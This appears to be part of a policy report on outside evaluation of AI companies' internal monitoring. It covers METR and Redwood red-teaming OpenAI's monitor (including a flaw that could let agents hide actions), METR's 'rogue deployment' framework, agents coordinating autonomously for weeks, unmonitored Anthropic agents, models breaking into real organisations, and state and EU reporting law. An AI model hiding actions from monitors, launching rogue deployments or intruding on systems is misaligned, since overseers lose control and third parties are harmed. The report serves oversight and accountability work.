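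An outsider with access to the systems can test the control. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor. They also estimated that, before late July 2026, the monitor was set up to read only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. OpenAI replied that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

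OpenAI had said that it monitored most of its internal coding work. The estimate of 75% to 94% is consistent with "most", but the unmonitored share could be anywhere from 6% to 25% of the traffic.

An outsider who can pick sessions at random can put a firm limit on this kind of gap. If a share $u$ of sessions goes unmonitored, the chance that a random sample of $n$ sessions contains none of them is

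$$(1-u)^n$$

If 1% of sessions are unmonitored, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including none of them. So if all 300 were monitored, the unmonitored share is probably below 1%. The calculation fails if the company picks the sample or if the list it is drawn from is incomplete. Agents started outside the usual system are the most likely to be missing from that list.

### METR's report on four companies

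METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, applied these methods to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR also drew on its own tests, public documents, and an earlier exercise in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

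METR wanted to know whether the companies' own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents are able to take), motive (whether they might try), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place).

METR concluded that in February and March 2026, internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, so a company that took strong security measures could presumably have shut one down. METR predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially within months.

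METR wrote only "plausibly" and did not claim to have found a rogue deployment. The events at OpenAI that summer fit METR's conclusion fairly well, although OpenAI had started those agents itself. The agents coordinated for weeks but stopped when OpenAI shut down the runs.

METR was unusually open about the weaknesses of its own process. Any company could leave the pilot without public notice any time before it approved the release of private information, so readers can't tell whether any company joined and left besides the four that stayed to the end. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

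METR also depends on good relations with the companies. It says this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and made METR slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

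These pressures all favour the companies, so METR had strong reason to be careful before stating that small rogue deployments were plausible. That makes this finding easier to believe. The more reassuring finding, that such deployments would not be robust, depends more on what the companies chose to share about their security. The pilot was stricter than earlier reviews in that the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits and additions in response.

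### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents the company's own case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It covers models up to July 15, including "Model 2", which thezvi describes as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and meant only for internal use.

The section on misalignment divides the risk into three parts. Some misalignment is known. Some may be unknown and pervasive, meaning that it would show up across a broad range of situations. The rest may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each part $i$, Anthropic considers the probability $P_i$ that the misalignment exists, the harm $H_i$ it would be expected to cause, and the fraction $U_i$ of that harm that nothing would prevent:

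$$\text{risk} = \sum_i P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so Anthropic argues about each one qualitatively in the report. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because earlier models and its own tests had not revealed any. It expects little catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about. It is less sure about context-dependent misalignment, but argues that its controls would probably prevent the harm. These controls include automated review of transcripts after the fact, sandboxes, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block some actions. Together, the claims would support a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased.

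Part of the case for the controls, as thezvi summarises it, is that a model would have to think about a harmful plan many times to succeed even once, and would get caught at least once along the way. Many small chances of detection do add up to a large one, but only if a monitor is reading the transcripts.

In the same report, Anthropic disclosed an instance in which agents had run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. In such a case, the chance of catching each sign of a plan is zero, however many there are.

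The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour as well as against it. Outsiders would probably not have learned of the episode otherwise, and the company also reported unflattering facts about its training, such as that models' reasoning had been exposed to grading. Thezvi was moderately reassured, assuming Anthropic was not leaving out the worst of it, and praised the company for revealing things it did not have to.

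Thezvi was much more sceptical of the claim that Anthropic would notice serious misconduct. Anthropic had missed its own models' break-ins at real organisations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Thezvi also objected to the report's focus on eight specific routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Showing that a company is ready for the eight dangers it thought of is weak evidence that it is ready for others, and much of the damage at OpenAI was a by-product of agents pursuing other aims.

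Anthropic included Claude's review of the assessment. The review included a concern, which thezvi shared, that a company that knows what its tests measure may end up with models that do well on the tests for that reason. It is useful to get this concern from a model, but Claude is hardly an independent judge of its own safety. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so when thezvi wrote.

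### Agreement for the wrong reason

METR reviewed the misalignment section anyway, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

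In the formula above, a small $H$ makes the product small whatever the value of $U$, so a low risk estimate doesn't show that the controls work. Two parties can agree that the risk is low even if one of them has little faith in the monitoring. If the next model could do ten times as much harm, Anthropic would have to cut the unprevented fraction to a tenth of its current value to keep the risk the same, and METR's review gives little reason to expect that it could.

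The review was light because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could compare the public and private accounts but could not test a monitor. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the text, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

METR had partly agreed with Anthropic before. In March, METR (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It noted some minor misconduct that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence isn't available for a model like Model 2, which the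 public never uses.

In May, METR (2026) disagreed more openly with Anthropic. It did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low.

| METR's review | What Anthropic had concluded | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Very low risk from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
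| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | The report did not adequately support this |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment | Agreed, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might already have been crossed |

### What the private version added

The November review shows most clearly what an outsider can learn from private evidence. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research. In the public version of its August report, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low,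 but said that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

That difference could arise without anyone lying. A figure of 1.97 is below 2, but a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably imagine something further away. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. On November 10, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed, so the timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

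METR had far more access for this work than for the October review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

More access also led to more redaction. METR could share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could accelerate other developers, which is a fair concern when the subject is how to build models faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings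 depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgement, but they know how much they are taking on trust, which they might not have known under the rules of the spring pilot. The concern about competitors applies less to controls. A company could publish the share of agent sessions it monitors without helping a rival train its models, though knowing exactly where the gaps are might help an attacker.

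### Scoring companies against their promises

Some researchers compare companies by scoring public evidence against a fixed list of promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

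A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, though the weights may still be protected. A company that guards its weights carefully and says nothing gets the same score as one that leaves them on an open server. The scores measure disclosure better than safety, and a company can raise its score by publishing more.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on public information and survey answers. In December 2025 the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and none of the other five got higher than a D. Experts can consider context that a rubric misses, but another panel might have graded the same evidence differently. By late 2026, the graded companies had newer models and, in some cases, different policies.

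Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. Thezvi accepts that a company must be able to relax a rule when it has good evidence, but wants a much higher standard for changes made when a model is about to cross a threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the same blogger, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's revised policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic would pass a check against its current policy but fail one against the old policy, so a score means little without the date of the promise being checked.

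### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun working under this arrangement. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish than METR.

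OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An evaluator who works inside the company can find things the company did not think to show anyone. A file about monitoring will cover only the agents the monitoring team knows about, but an evaluator with an employee's access can ask an engineer which agents run elsewhere and then look for their logs. An outsider might discover a case like Anthropic's unmonitored agents this way before the company writes it up.

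*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued a month before the announcement that METR could not do the job because it has too little independence and too few staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who generally could not audit someone they had lived with or dated.

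The record since then weakens the charge about METR's independence but doesn't refute it. METR's October and November reviews contained criticism of Anthropic, and METR published them weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. METR also has other sources of money, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But social ties are more likely to affect which questions an evaluator pursues than whether it publishes a finding it already has, and outsiders can't easily see which questions METR didn't ask.

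Gyges has a good case on staffing. METR spent about half a year of one person's work, spread across two and a half people over eleven weeks, on a single question. Six embedded staff could examine a few controls closely, but not every control at a company that keeps changing its models and tools. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. By rerunning a test each month, METR could detect when a control stops working, which it could not do with one careful inspection.

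The objection about authority is harder to answer. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. METR has access because Anthropic grants it, and METR can publish but cannot order anything to stop. In the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, what METR could examine depended on the access OpenAI gave it. OpenAI first planned for METR to spend two days on its premises, and METR got the additional data it needed because OpenAI twice invited it back. Anthropic has at least made its arrangement with METR public, so it could not end the arrangement as quietly as a company could leave METR's spring pilot.

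Giving an evaluator deep access also gives attackers another target. The more the evaluator can see inside several competing companies, the more attackers could steal by breaching it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What the law requires

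Laws could give evaluators some of the authority they lack, but most of the rules so far concern reporting rather than inspection. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do.

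That last rule makes companies' public documents stronger evidence, because a company now risks a fine if it claims a control it doesn't have. The rule does not require anyone to check these claims. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any.

California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework has to address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law's definition of an incident is narrower. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did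 not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so one like it would have to qualify mainly as deception, and a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that it does or that it doesn't.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Much of the act's final text comes from California's law, so it should treat internal use similarly. It does not require outside audits either.

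Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits will be required every year from 2028. How much they reveal about internal models will depend on what auditors are allowed to examine and whether they test controls or only read about them.

A law that mainly holds a company to its own framework gives it a strong incentive to write a cautious one. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin criticized Anthropic for having a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended this, too, as a matter of flexibility. Mowshowitz also reports that a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted would have overridden a good deal of state law.

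The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show they comply, sets the deadlines. A first report is due within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within 10 or 15 days for most other serious harm. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation of models, with some exceptions, such as models similar to one the company has already shown to be safe enough.

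These duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and they cover development as well as release. The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, so Anthropic's Model 2 might be exempt. The Hugging Face intrusion involved both kinds of model, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.
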